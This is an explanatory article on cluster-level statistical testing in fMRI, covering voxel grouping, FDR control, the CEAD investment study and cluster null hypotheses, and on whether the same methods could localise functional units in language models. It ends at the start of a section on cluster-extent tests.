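# Cluster-level testing in fMRI and in neural networks: can it localise functional units?

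## Voxels, network units and the question

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps activity in a living brain from outside the skull. The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small boxes, called voxels, and records one signal over time for each. To find which parts of the brain are involved in a task, researchers usually test every voxel separately. Some instead group neighbouring voxels with similar signals, reduce each group to a single signal, and test the groups. This is called cluster-level testing, and it relies on the fact that nearby brain tissue tends to do similar things.

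People who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem. A large language model computes with many thousands of internal numbers, and researchers want to know which ones matter for reading a sentence, refusing a request or solving an equation. The brain-imaging steps might find them, but the numbers inside a network have no obvious neighbours. No published study seems to have run the whole fMRI procedure on an ordinary network. The available evidence comes from statistical theory, studies that borrow some of the steps, and experiments that switch off parts of a network.

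### What a voxel records

Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, describes a typical scan as a grid of 64 × 64 × 30 voxels (122,880 in all), each about 3 × 3 × 5 mm. The scanner acquires one volume in about two seconds and repeats this 100 to 2,000 times while the person performs a task. This produces roughly 100,000 time series.

The scanner detects blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. Unlike oxygenated haemoglobin, deoxygenated haemoglobin has magnetic properties that weaken the scanner's signal. When neurons in a region become more active, the vessels bring in more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses, so the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. This is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It starts to rise about two seconds after the neurons become active and peaks five to eight seconds after they do,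 although the neural activity itself unfolds over tens of milliseconds. Heat, slow drift in the machine, head movements, breathing and heartbeat all add noise to the signal.

*Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* puts the number of neurons in a small fMRI voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres at 16,000 to 24,000. At that density, Lindquist's typical voxel of 45 cubic millimetres would hold around 700,000. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, a re-analysis of simultaneous fMRI and electrode recordings from macaques, found that some neurons inside a voxel correlate positively with its signal at rest and others negatively. The cells most clearly identifiable as inhibitory all correlated positively, while the rest were evenly split between positive and negative correlations.

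Even the link between the BOLD signal and energy use is looser than the textbook account above suggests. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured the BOLD signal and oxygen metabolism in 40 people during mental arithmetic and memory tasks. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen metabolism moved in the opposite direction. This can happen because the signal reflects the balance between oxygen supply and oxygen use. In a standard model of the blood response, if oxygen use rises by 23% and blood flow by only 5%, the BOLD signal falls.

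fMRI signals are also spatially blurred. *Size of the spatial correlation between ECoG and fMRI activity* compared fMRI with recordings from implanted electrodes in 19 people who performed the same movement task. The two matched best when the researchers averaged the BOLD signal around each electrode with a bell-shaped weighting 9 mm wide. Adjacent voxels share blood vessels, and most analysts blur the images further to suppress noise. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, calculated that after blurring with a kernel two voxels wide, more than 90% of the signal at any location comes from the surrounding voxels. So adjacent voxels have similar signals partly because neighbouring tissue works together, and partly because of shared blood vessels and data processing.

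### Contrasts and the general linear model

The brain is always active, so the BOLD signal during a task is hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers therefore use two conditions that ideally differ in only one respect. To find the language areas, they have people read sentences and lists of non-words. Both involve looking at strings of letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The difference in activity between the condition of interest and the matched control is called a contrast.

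The usual tool for estimating a contrast is the general linear model, a form of multiple regression. For a single voxel it reads

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the voxel's time series and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each column of $X$ is a prediction for one condition. To build it, the analyst takes the condition's schedule (1 while sentences are on the screen, 0 otherwise) and convolves it with the standard shape of the blood response, so that the predicted signal rises and falls with the right delay. Extra columns can absorb drift and head movement. The vector $\beta$ holds the amplitudes, which the analyst fits to the data.

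With one amplitude for sentences and one for non-words, the contrast is the weight vector $c = (1, -1)$, and $c^T\beta$ is simply the first amplitude minus the second. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a t-value:

$$t = \frac{c^T\hat\beta}{\mathrm{SE}(c^T\hat\beta)}$$

The null hypothesis is that the voxel responds equally to both conditions. The p-value is the probability of getting a t-value at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Analysts repeat the calculation at every voxel and colour in the ones that pass a threshold, which produces the pictures of brains with bright patches. Lindquist points out that the model treats neighbouring voxels as independent, which they generally are not, and that even a small error in the assumed shape of the blood response can greatly reduce power or increase the number of false positives.

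### A hundred thousand tests at once

An fMRI experiment may involve more than 100,000 tests, as Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016) note in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Even at a threshold of p < 0.001, 100,000 tests would produce about 100 false hits by chance, and at the conventional 0.05 they would produce 5,000. In *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009) describe a scan that Bennett and others made of a dead Atlantic salmon. The standard analysis with an uncorrected threshold showed clusters of active voxels in the fish's brain, which disappeared with any correction for multiple testing.

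One of the two main kinds of correction controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so holding the FWER at 0.05 over 100,000 voxels requires p ≤ 0.0000005 at each voxel. The other kind controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. A researcher who sets the FDR at 0.05 accepts that, on average, up to one in twenty reported voxels is a false positive.

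The standard recipe for FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the $V$ p-values from smallest to largest, choose a tolerable rate $q$, and find the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{iq}{V}$$

Everything up to that rank counts as a discovery. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* with 17 p-values and $q$ = 0.20. The sixth smallest is 0.066, just under its limit of 6 × 0.20 / 17 ≈ 0.071, and no larger p-value falls below its own limit, so six tests pass. Bonferroni at 0.20 would apply a single limit of about 0.012 and pass two.

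How much this matters depends on the data, but a simulation by Bennett and colleagues illustrates it. They put a 50 × 50 square of true signal in the middle of a noisy 100 × 100 image. Testing each pixel at 0.05 with no correction detected 80% of the signal but also produced many false positives. Bonferroni correction eliminated the false positives but detected only 16% of the signal. FDR control detected 54%, and 4.9% of the pixels it reported were false positives.

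FDR control has a drawback for localisation, though. A procedure that controls the FWER over the whole brain also controls it within every part of the brain, but Winkler and colleagues stress that this does not hold for FDR. Suppose an analysis reports 1,000 voxels at an FDR of 0.05, and 50 of them are false positives. Forty of those 50 could fall in a single patch of 60 reported voxels. A researcher who then singled out that patch as a region for the task would be mostly wrong, even after doing the correction properly.

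### Units and their activations

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of blocks, and each block updates it, drawing on the lists for other tokens in the text. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 model, the list has 4,096 entries and there are 32 blocks. Each entry at the output of each block is a unit, and the number it holds for a given input is its activation. That makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, which happens to be close to the voxel count of a typical brain scan. (Blocks also contain hidden layers of their own, whose entries researchers usually call neurons. Those are units too, but this count leaves them out.)

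AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the neuroscientists' language contrast on units of this kind. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, recorded every unit's activation for each one, and computed a Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. For unit $j$, with averages $\bar a_j$ and variances $s_j^2$ over sentences ($S$) and non-words ($N$):

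$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{S} - \bar a_j^{N}}{\sqrt{(s_j^{S})^2/240 + (s_j^{N})^2/240}}$$

They then ranked the units by t-value and, in their main comparisons, took up to the top 1% as the model's "language network". In Llama, 1% is about 1,300 units. Every network has a top 1%, even one where no unit differs between the conditions, so ranking the units does not test whether any of them differ.

In some ways a network is much easier to study than a brain. The researcher can read every activation exactly, with no blood response to model and no scanner drift, and the same sentence always produces the same activations. The variation in the t-test therefore comes from differences between sentences, and a small p-value means that the difference between conditions would probably hold up on more sentences of the same kind. The multiple-testing problem is unchanged, because at p < 0.001, 131,072 tests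 would give about 131 false hits.

Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, have a more orderly layout. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the image, each of which detects one feature, such as an edge at a certain angle. The results form one map per feature. A unit is one feature at one position, and its activation is the strength of the filter's response there. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* uses this layout to simulate an fMRI scan of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Each simulated voxel is a weighted average of the activations of nearby units.

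To say that a unit "tracks a behaviour" is to make a statistical claim of the same type as the language contrast. Take refusal. A researcher collects prompts that the model refuses and similar prompts that it answers, and the null hypothesis for unit $j$ is

$$E[a_j \mid \text{refuses}] = E[a_j \mid \text{answers}]$$

The unit tracks refusal if its average activation differs between the two sets by more than the ordinary variation among prompts would explain. For a behaviour that comes in degrees, the test is whether the unit's activation correlates with the behaviour. Both tests depend on how well the prompts are matched in other respects. If the refused prompts mention weapons more often, a unit that responds to weapon words will pass the test even if it has nothing to do with refusal.

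### Neighbours, and three different claims

Everything so far carries over from voxels to units without much trouble, except the grouping step. Anatomy determines a voxel's neighbours, and they carry similar signals. Units 1,207 and 1,208 of a Llama block are adjacent only in the numbering, and shuffling the numbering (along with the matching weights) would not change what the network computes. Grouping units by index would therefore amount to grouping them at random.

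Cluster-level testing of a network therefore needs a substitute for position. Possible substitutes include the few real axes that networks have, such as the order of the blocks; similarity in the units' activity or weights; and a map that special training gives the units. It is an open question whether groups built in any of these ways correspond to functional parts of the network.

The answer also depends on what one means by a functional part. Suppose a group of 300 units in Llama has a higher average activation for sentences than for non-words, and the difference remains significant after correction. The most modest conclusion is that the group's activity is associated with language. That could be true of many groups. If a third of all units respond more to sentences and the rest show no difference, 300 units drawn at random will probably pass the same test.

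Localisation is the stronger claim that the group is a distinct, identifiable part of the network, that the units inside it differ from the units outside, and that its boundary would fall in roughly the same place on fresh data. A significant result for the group as a whole does not establish any of these three things.

Production is the claim that the model's handling of language depends on the group. Even a large t-value cannot show this, because a unit may carry information that the rest of the network never uses. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by setting the units to zero (ablation) and checking whether language performance falls more than when they zero the same number of random units. For the human brain, the comparable evidence comes from injury. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of people with damage confined to the language areas, who lose much of their language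 but largely keep arithmetic and general reasoning. Their own results show why production needs a separate test. When they replaced the language contrast with contrasts for reasoning and for understanding other minds, ranking still gave them a top 1% in every model, but ablating those units did more harm than ablating random ones in only a few models.

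## How fMRI analysis groups voxels and tests the groups

In cluster-level testing, the voxels' positions matter mainly in the first step, when the analyst divides the brain into contiguous patches. The final regression works the same way whether a series comes from one voxel, a patch of cortex or an arbitrary list of network units.

*Portfolio Decisions and Brain Reactions via the CEAD method* (Majer, Mohr and colleagues, 2020; first appeared in 2016) provides a full worked example from a study of investment decisions. CEAD stands for Cluster, Estimation, Activation and Decision, the method's four steps.

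### Cutting the brain into patches

Majer and colleagues treat the brain as a graph, meaning a set of points joined by links. Each voxel is a point, and a link joins two voxels only if they touch. In a three-dimensional grid a voxel touches up to 26 others, counting those that share a face, an edge or a corner. The weight of a link is the correlation between the two voxels' time series, $Y_j$ and $Y_{j'}$, with negative correlations set to zero:

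$$w(j,j') = \begin{cases} \max\{\mathrm{corr}(Y_j, Y_{j'}),\, 0\} & \text{if } j \text{ and } j' \text{ touch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule removes almost all possible links. A brain of 200,000 voxels, roughly the number in this study, has about 20 billion pairs of voxels, and at most 2.6 million of those pairs touch.

The next task is to split the graph where its links are weak. The obvious approach is to look for the split that severs the least total weight, but this tends to shave single voxels off the edge, because a voxel there has few links to sever. The normalised cut, a method from image processing, corrects for this. To split a set of voxels $R$ into two parts $P$ and $Q$, it minimises

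$$N_{cut}(P,Q) = \frac{w(P,Q)}{w(P,R)} + \frac{w(P,Q)}{w(Q,R)}$$

where $w(A,B)$ is the sum of $w(j,j')$ over all voxels $j$ in $A$ and $j'$ in $B$. The numerator is the weight that the split severs. Each denominator is the total weight of the links that one part's voxels have to anything in $R$, including each other, so a small part with few links makes the cost high.

Suppose five voxels lie in a row, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The first link is the weakest, but cutting it would isolate the first voxel and give a normalised cut value of 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/4.4 ≈ 1.05. Cutting the third link gives a lower value, 0.3/2.5 + 0.3/2.1 ≈ 0.26, so the normalised cut separates the first three voxels from the last two.

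The algorithm starts with the whole brain as one cluster and keeps splitting until it reaches a number of clusters that the analyst has chosen. Finding the exact best split of a large graph is computationally infeasible, so in practice the software solves an easier problem. It assigns each voxel a number $y_j$ so as to minimise

$$\frac{\sum w(j,j')\,(y_j - y_{j'})^2}{\sum d_j\, y_j^2}$$

where the top sum runs over linked pairs and $d_j$ is the total weight of voxel $j$'s links. (A side condition rules out giving every voxel the same number.) Strongly linked voxels end up with similar numbers, and the software divides the voxels according to those numbers. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix built from the weights, which computers can find quickly. Methods that work this way go by the name of spectral clustering.

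Clusters can also grow from the bottom up. Jenatton, Gramfort and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-scale Mining of fMRI Data with Hierarchical Structured Sparsity*, use Ward's algorithm, in which every voxel starts as its own cluster. At each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. For clusters $c_1$ and $c_2$ with mean signals $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$, the added variation is

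$$\Delta(c_1,c_2) = \frac{|c_1||c_2|}{|c_1|+|c_2|}\,\lVert \bar x_1 - \bar x_2 \rVert^2$$

If two single voxels differ by a squared distance of 1, merging them increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.5. Merging two clusters of 100 voxels whose means differ by the same amount increases it by 50. The algorithm therefore tends to merge small clusters first. Ordinary Ward clustering can merge any two clusters, but the fMRI version can merge only clusters that are next to each other in the brain.

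*k*-means, a standard clustering method, groups voxels by how similar their signals are and ignores their position, so one cluster can consist of several separate regions. According to *Machine learning for neuroimaging with scikit-learn*, a guide to using a popular software library on brain scans, *k*-means can produce many more regions than the number of clusters the analyst asked for, some of them tiny.

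Majer and colleagues build on cluster-based analysis, an older method with a simpler rule. It joins each voxel to the neighbour it correlates with most strongly, after adjusting for the greater distance to diagonal neighbours (Breznik, Malmberg and colleagues, 2020, *Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging*). The clusters are very small, but they still cut the number of tests by at least half.

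### Ready-made atlases and the number of patches

Researchers can also take their patches from a published atlas. Craddock, James and colleagues (2012) produced a standard one in *A whole brain fMRI atlas generated via spatially constrained spectral clustering*. They applied the normalised cut to scans of people at rest, linking only voxels that touch. The download page, *Whole brain atlases generated by parcellation*, lists a sample of 41 healthy adults and offers versions with 10 to 1,000 regions. Some versions measure the similarity of two voxels by correlating their time series. Others compare how the two voxels correlate with the rest of the brain, and one variant ignores the signals and considers only whether the voxels touch.

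An atlas also lets researchers match clusters across people. When each brain is clustered separately, cluster 412 in one brain has no counterpart in another. The same page describes a two-stage method for a later atlas based on 650 people. The software first clusters each brain separately. For every pair of voxels, it then calculates the share of people in whom both fell into the same cluster, and runs the clustering again on those shares.

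It is less clear how much the signals contribute to these atlases. Craddock and colleagues compared their atlas with a random division of the brain and found that the two did about equally well on most measures. The number of regions mattered more than how the researchers drew them. Existing anatomical atlases did poorly because their regions contained voxels with quite different signals.

Thirion, Varoquaux and colleagues (2014), in *Which fMRI clustering gives good brain parcellations?*, tested several ways of grouping voxels on scans of 128 people who performed short tasks such as reading, mental arithmetic and pressing buttons. In comparisons using 158 regions, an anatomical atlas fitted the activity worst. Patches based only on the voxels' coordinates fitted it better, and spectral clustering did no better than those patches. The researchers explain that spectral clustering works well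 when clusters are easy to tell apart, but fMRI data are so noisy that the method mostly follows geometry. Ward's algorithm beat the geometric patches in every comparison at this size, including when the researchers drew the regions on one dataset and tested them on another. Regions drawn by *k*-means fitted their own dataset best but fitted other datasets badly. The researchers recommend Ward's algorithm unless the analyst wants only a small number of regions.

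A normalised-cut cluster is a compact patch with fairly uniform signals, but these results suggest that its edges may depend more on the shape of the brain and the number of clusters than on any functional border.

There is no single right number of clusters either. When Thirion and colleagues repeated the clustering on different samples of people, they found that the patches were most reproducible with around 200 clusters, but that between 3,000 and 7,000 were needed to fit the activity best. Craddock and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Atlases with 200 regions or fewer were easier to match to known anatomy, while those with 600 or 1,000 better preserved the patterns between individual voxels.

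The behaviour under study can also guide the choice of regions. Michel, Gramfort and colleagues (2011), in *A supervised clustering approach for fMRI-based inference of brain states*, first build a Ward tree without using the behaviour. The tree's root is the whole brain, its leaves are single voxels, and each branching point is a possible split. Working down from the root, the algorithm tries splitting each current region in two, averages the signal in each region, and keeps the split that best predicts the behaviour. It repeats this at every step, which can leave large regions intact where detail adds nothing and divide others finely. On simulated and real scans, the method predicted better than standard voxel-based approaches. Because the behaviour helps to choose the regions, a fair assessment requires data not used to choose them, and Michel and colleagues held some back for this.

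Jenatton and colleagues use the same kind of tree in a single regression that includes every region at every scale. A penalty lets a small region contribute only if the larger region containing it does too. Both methods combine many regions into one prediction, whereas cluster-level testing evaluates each region separately and so needs a single series per cluster.

### Reducing a patch to one series

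The simplest summary is the mean. For a cluster of $J$ voxels, the value at time $t$ is

$$\bar Y_t = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{t,j}$$

Cluster-based analysis averages the signal across the voxels in a cluster. Averaging preserves any response the voxels share and partly cancels fluctuations specific to single voxels. But it gives every voxel the same weight, which wastes information if the response is strong at one end of the cluster and faint at the other.

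Majer and colleagues use a dynamic semiparametric factor model instead. With one factor, it describes the signal of voxel $j$, at position $X_j$, as

$$Y_{t,j} = m_0(X_j) + Z_t\, m_1(X_j) + \varepsilon_{t,j}$$

Here $m_0$ is a fixed baseline map of the cluster, $Z_t$ is a single time series common to all its voxels, $m_1$ is a map of how strongly each voxel follows that series, and $\varepsilon_{t,j}$ is noise. The software builds the maps from smooth curves called splines and finds the series and maps that minimise the squared error. $Z_t$ then represents the whole cluster.

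The scale and sign of this series are arbitrary, because doubling $Z_t$ and halving $m_1$ leaves the fit unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. The analyst must therefore choose a convention before comparing clusters or people. The model also uses the voxels' positions a second time, because $m_1$ has to vary smoothly across space. Once the groups exist, taking a mean does not need the positions, and neither does principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the series with the greatest variance.

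A cluster can have more than one factor. Majer and colleagues used only one because additional factors would be harder to interpret, even though they would fit the data better.

### Testing the summaries

The test fits the same general linear model to the cluster's summary instead of a single voxel's time series, so the null hypothesis concerns the whole cluster. Software often converts the resulting t-value to a Z-score, the equivalent value on the standard normal distribution.

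Fewer tests require a less severe correction. In a one-sided test, a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 requires a Z-score of about 5.0 for 200,000 voxels and about 3.9 for 1,000 clusters. An analyst can instead control the false discovery rate, which for clusters is the expected share of reported clusters that are false. Each false cluster counts once, whether it contains 10 voxels or 300.

### Nineteen people choosing investments

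In the CEAD study, 19 people each made 256 choices in the scanner. Each choice was between a bond that paid a fixed 5% and a risky investment, which was either a single asset or an equal mix of two. The screen showed the risky investment's past returns, which averaged between 5% and 11%. The study measured risk by their standard deviation, which ranged from 2% to 8%. The scanner took 1,400 images per person, one every two seconds.

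Majer and colleagues divided each brain separately into 1,000 clusters. They chose that number because they expected the responses to be faint and local, and because the factor model works best on uniform clusters. The average cluster contained 207 voxels, about the volume of a cube with 12 mm sides. The largest had 353 voxels and the smallest had only one, despite the normalisation.

Preprocessing resampled the scanner's 3 mm voxels onto a 2 mm grid, so 207 voxels correspond to about 61 original ones. Interpolation therefore accounts for some of the correlation between neighbouring voxels.

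The researchers fitted one factor to every cluster in every person, which produced 19,000 time series, and tested these for a response to the choices. Each person had different clusters, so the researchers could not test a common list of 1,000 clusters across the group. They used standard software for the group analysis and counted a region as active if its Z-score exceeded 3.09 over at least 20 neighbouring voxels.

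A Z-score of 3.09 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.001, uncorrected for the number of tests. The 20-voxel minimum removes isolated false positives, but it does not hold the error rate at a known level. It is also easy to meet when the average cluster is ten times that size.

Nine regions passed the test, including some that handle vision and movement, as expected when people look at a screen and press a button. The regions of interest were the anterior insula on both sides (part of the cortex folded deep inside the brain) and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes). Earlier studies had linked these regions to decisions under risk. The same regions appeared whether the researchers analysed single investments, the two kinds of portfolio or all the choices together.

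Majer and colleagues also ran the analysis with cluster means and with single voxels, and tried all three methods on simulated data:

| Highest Z-score | Single voxel | One factor per cluster | Cluster mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left anterior insula | 4.58 | 4.13 | 4.08 |
| Right anterior insula | 5.24 | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 4.56 | 4.43 | 3.88 |
| Simulated cluster, spatially correlated noise | 30.54 | 27.96 | 27.48 |

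The best single voxel scored highest every time, and the factor always beat the mean. On these numbers, clustering did not produce a stronger peak. It may still have an advantage after correction, because the voxel analysis involves far more tests. If the group analysis had used one common set of 1,000 clusters, all three factor scores would have passed the Bonferroni limit of 3.9. Only the right insula would have passed the voxel limit of 5.0. (Bonferroni is harsh on voxels, since it takes no account of the correlation between neighbours, so this exaggerates the difference.)

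The simulation shows why the peak can mislead. Majer and colleagues created a cluster of 252 voxels that all carried the same response, which weakened towards one corner. When the noise was independent between voxels, every method gave a Z-score above 100. After they smoothed the noise spatially, so that it correlated at 0.97 between neighbouring voxels, the scores fell to those in the table. The average single voxel scored 26.34, a little below both cluster summaries. The peak score of 30.54 came from the best of 252 voxels, which a researcher could not have identified in advance.

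All of these scores are at least eight times the threshold of 3.09, so the simulation cannot show which method would be best at detecting a faint response. It also includes two checks for false positives, one in which the cluster contained only noise and one in which the voxels shared a signal unrelated to the choices. No method reached the threshold in either check, and the highest score was 1.90, again from the best single voxel.

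### From clusters to risk attitudes

The final step of CEAD relates the cluster series to behaviour. Majer and colleagues assumed that person $i$ values an investment $x$ at

$$V_i(x) = \bar x - \phi_i\, S(x)$$

where $\bar x$ is its average return, $S(x)$ its standard deviation and $\phi_i$ the person's dislike of risk. An investment with an average return of 9% and a standard deviation of 6% is worth 6% to someone with $\phi = 0.5$, who should prefer it to the 5% bond. To someone with $\phi = 1$ it is worth 3%, and the bond is better. The researchers estimated $\phi$ from each person's choices, and the results ranged from −0.07, which is very slightly risk-seeking, to 1.09.

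For the brain measure, they averaged each cluster's factor series over the four images after a choice appeared and subtracted its value when the choice appeared. They averaged this difference over all 256 choices to get one number per region per person, then regressed $\phi$ on the numbers for the three regions.

Responses in the left and right insula both predicted risk attitude (p of about 0.01 for each), and the model explained 47% of the variation between people (36% after adjusting for the number of predictors). The coefficients were negative, so people with larger insula responses were less averse to risk. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex responded clearly to the choices, but its response did not significantly predict risk attitude (p = 0.126). A region can therefore be active during a task even if its activity does not explain why people perform the task differently.

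Nineteen people is a small sample for a regression with three predictors. As a check, the researchers kept only the two insula responses, left out one person at a time, fitted the model to the others and predicted the left-out person's $\phi$. The average error was 0.257. Seven of the 19 true values fell outside their 95% prediction intervals, when only about one should have, so the intervals were much too narrow. Weighting the four images differently reduced the average error to 0.202, but the researchers chose the weights to minimise that same error, so it would probably be higher on new people.

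### What smoothness contributes

Neighbouring parts of the cortex respond alike even in images that have not been blurred. In *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance-controlled boundary coefficient*, Zhi, King and colleagues (2022) analysed existing, spatially unsmoothed scans of 24 people who had performed a wide range of motor, mental and social tasks. Points closer together on the cortex responded more similarly across the tasks. Cluster-level testing depends on this similarity between neighbours to strengthen the signal, keep the choice of groups manageable and make a group's location meaningful.

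Averaging preserves whatever neighbouring voxels share, so it helps only to the extent that they share more response than noise. Neighbours tend to share a response, but they can also share noise. In the CEAD simulation, spatially correlated noise lowered the Z-scores from above 100 to about 30.

Smoothness also makes it reasonable to consider only contiguous groups. Ten voxels in a row can be split into two contiguous groups in 9 ways, compared with 511 if any voxels could go together. The difference is far larger for a whole brain, and the Ward tree reduces the options further, to one set of nested regions. Requiring contiguity rules out few good groups in the brain, because a voxel's neighbours are usually among the voxels most similar to it. If similar elements were scattered, the same restriction would rule out the best groups.

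A cluster in the brain has coordinates in millimetres, which another laboratory can look up in other people. Brains never line up voxel for voxel, even after software has warped them to a common shape, but if the signal is smooth, a slightly misaligned voxel still covers tissue that behaves similarly. Jenatton and colleagues give this as a reason for averaging over regions when a study compares people. Coordinates also let researchers measure how far apart two analyses place an effect. In the CEAD study, the peaks from the factor analysis lay about 6, 14 and 18 mm from the single-voxel peaks in the left insula, right insula and prefrontal cortex, respectively. The last two distances are larger than the width of an average cluster.

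A location is easier to establish than a border, because nearby points on the cortex respond similarly, which makes almost any compact patch look like a unit. When Zhi and colleagues divided the cortex into 162 regions at random, pairs of points in the same region were 14.5 mm apart on average, and pairs in adjacent regions were 25.5 mm apart. Points in the same region therefore had more similar responses because they were closer together. To remove this advantage, Zhi and colleagues compared only pairs separated by the same distance. On artificial maps with no systematic borders, this shrank the apparent difference in similarity between within-region and between-region pairs about sixtyfold for the finest random division.

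On real data, some borders survived the correction. Common anatomical atlases were no better than chance at predicting where responses to tasks changed, but atlases based on scans of people at rest were better than chance. In one widely used 17-network atlas, pairs of points in the same region had correlations about 0.1 higher than equally distant pairs in different regions.

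## What a significant cluster shows

A cluster can pass the test even if most of its voxels do not respond to the task. This follows from the hypothesis being tested, which Benjamini and Heller (2007) set out in *False discovery rates for spatial signals*. They observe that researchers usually test locations one at a time but report clusters of neighbouring locations, so the cluster seems to be what they want to test.

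### The cluster null hypothesis

Let $\mu_{ij}$ be the true response of voxel $j$ in cluster $i$, which has $m_i$ voxels. The null hypothesis for the cluster is

$$H_i:\ \mu_{i1} = \mu_{i2} = \dots = \mu_{im_i} = 0$$

The null hypothesis for a cluster is that there is no signal at any location in it. A single responding voxel makes this false, so rejecting it means only that there is signal somewhere in the cluster.

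Suppose a cluster has 100 voxels with independent noise, and the analyst tests their average. The cluster's expected Z-score is the sum of the voxels' expected Z-scores divided by $\sqrt{100}$. If every voxel has an expected score of 0.4, the cluster's is 40/10 = 4. It is also 4 if ten voxels have expected scores of 4 and the other 90 have 0, or if one voxel has 40 and the rest have 0. The expected test result is therefore the same for a faint response across the whole cluster as for a very strong response in a single voxel.

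A non-significant average is just as hard to interpret. If half the voxels respond positively and half negatively, the average may be zero even though the null hypothesis is false for every voxel.

### False clusters and false voxels

Benjamini and Heller propose controlling the false discovery rate on clusters, which counts every false cluster once, whatever its size. They also define a weighted version. With $w_i$ as the weight of cluster $i$, and the ratio counted as zero when nothing is rejected, it is

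$$\mathrm{WFDR} = E\left[\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{rejected and null}} w_i}{\sum_{i\ \text{rejected}} w_i}\right]$$

A natural choice is to weight each cluster by its number of voxels, so that errors about large clusters count for more. Suppose an analysis finds ten significant clusters, nine of 10 voxels and one of 300, and only the large one is null. One in ten clusters is a false discovery, but the size-weighted share is 300/390, or 77%.

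Even the size-weighted rate counts each cluster as either a true or a false discovery, so it does not measure the error rate for voxels. If only one voxel in the 300-voxel cluster responded, the whole cluster would count as a true discovery, and the other 299 would not count as errors.

Controlling the false discovery rate for voxels does not control it for clusters. Chumbley and Friston (2009), in *False discovery rate revisited*, imagine an analysis that reports 100 voxels. Ninety-five form one truly active region, and five are false positives scattered around the brain. Five of the six reported regions are then false, even though only 5% of the voxels are.

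Chumbley and Friston also object to the idea of a voxel with no signal. fMRI signals spread through blood vessels and image processing, so after smoothing, a response in one place leaves a trace everywhere. To demonstrate this, they placed a square of true signal in a noisy image, blurred the image, and tested it with the voxel FDR set at 5%. Counting everything outside the original square as inactive, they found that about 20% to 50% of the reported voxels were false, depending on the size of the square. Many of those voxels contained some signal that the blurring had moved there. They conclude that researchers should make claims about peaks and regions and stop calling individual voxels active.

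Taken literally, this objection also applies to Benjamini and Heller's hypothesis. If every voxel contains a trace of signal, no cluster is null, and a large enough study would reject the null hypothesis for every cluster. In practice, a rejection is informative only if the analyst can treat very weak signals as absent.

### Testing clusters and then trimming them

A significant cluster may be mostly inactive, so Benjamini and Heller add a second stage. After testing the clusters, they test the individual locations inside the significant ones and remove those without evidence of signal.

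The second stage cannot reuse the ordinary voxel p-values. A cluster passes the first stage partly because of its noise, so the voxels in a rejected cluster tend to have noise that points in the direction of a response. The p-value for voxel $j$ has to allow for this:

$$p_j = P(Z_j \ge z_j \mid \text{the cluster was rejected})$$

where the probability assumes that voxel $j$ has no signal.

The correction can be large. Suppose a cluster of four voxels with independent noise and no signal passes the first stage if its combined Z-score exceeds 2. A voxel without signal normally exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time, but in clusters that pass, it does so about 30% of the time. The voxel threshold would have to rise to about 2.6 to bring the rate back to 5%. The bias is smaller if the other three voxels respond strongly, because the cluster would then have passed regardless of the noise in the fourth.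 The right p-value for one voxel therefore depends on how much signal the rest of its cluster contains.

The number of voxels left at the end depends heavily on how strict the second stage is. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst has 232 voxels in 20 clusters, fixed in advance, and gets these results:

| Analysis | Error rate allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test the clusters | 0.05 of clusters | 14 clusters, containing 195 voxels |
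| Trim the rejected clusters, lenient | 0.25 of voxels | 118 voxels |
| Trim the rejected clusters, strict | 0.05 of voxels | 34 voxels |
| Test every voxel separately | 0.05 of voxels | 36 voxels |

The 195 voxels in the first row are all the voxels in clusters that have signal somewhere, so their count can't be fairly compared with the last row's. At the lenient setting, up to about 30 of the 118 remaining voxels could be false on average. The last two rows give a fair comparison because both methods are equally strict about single voxels. Trimming finds 34 voxels and ordinary testing finds 36, so clustering does not improve localisation in this example. It does provide evidence of signal in 14 of the 20 areas, which may be enough if the areas themselves are of interest.

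With other data, trimming could find more voxels than ordinary testing, but it isn't guaranteed to. Averaging a cluster's voxels can strengthen the evidence that they contain a response, but it discards the differences between voxels that the analyst needs to locate the response.

### Clusters taken from the tested map

Cluster-level testing fixes the clusters first and then tests a summary of each. Most fMRI papers that report significant clusters instead use the cluster-extent test, which starts with a map of single-voxel statistics and finds the clusters in that map.

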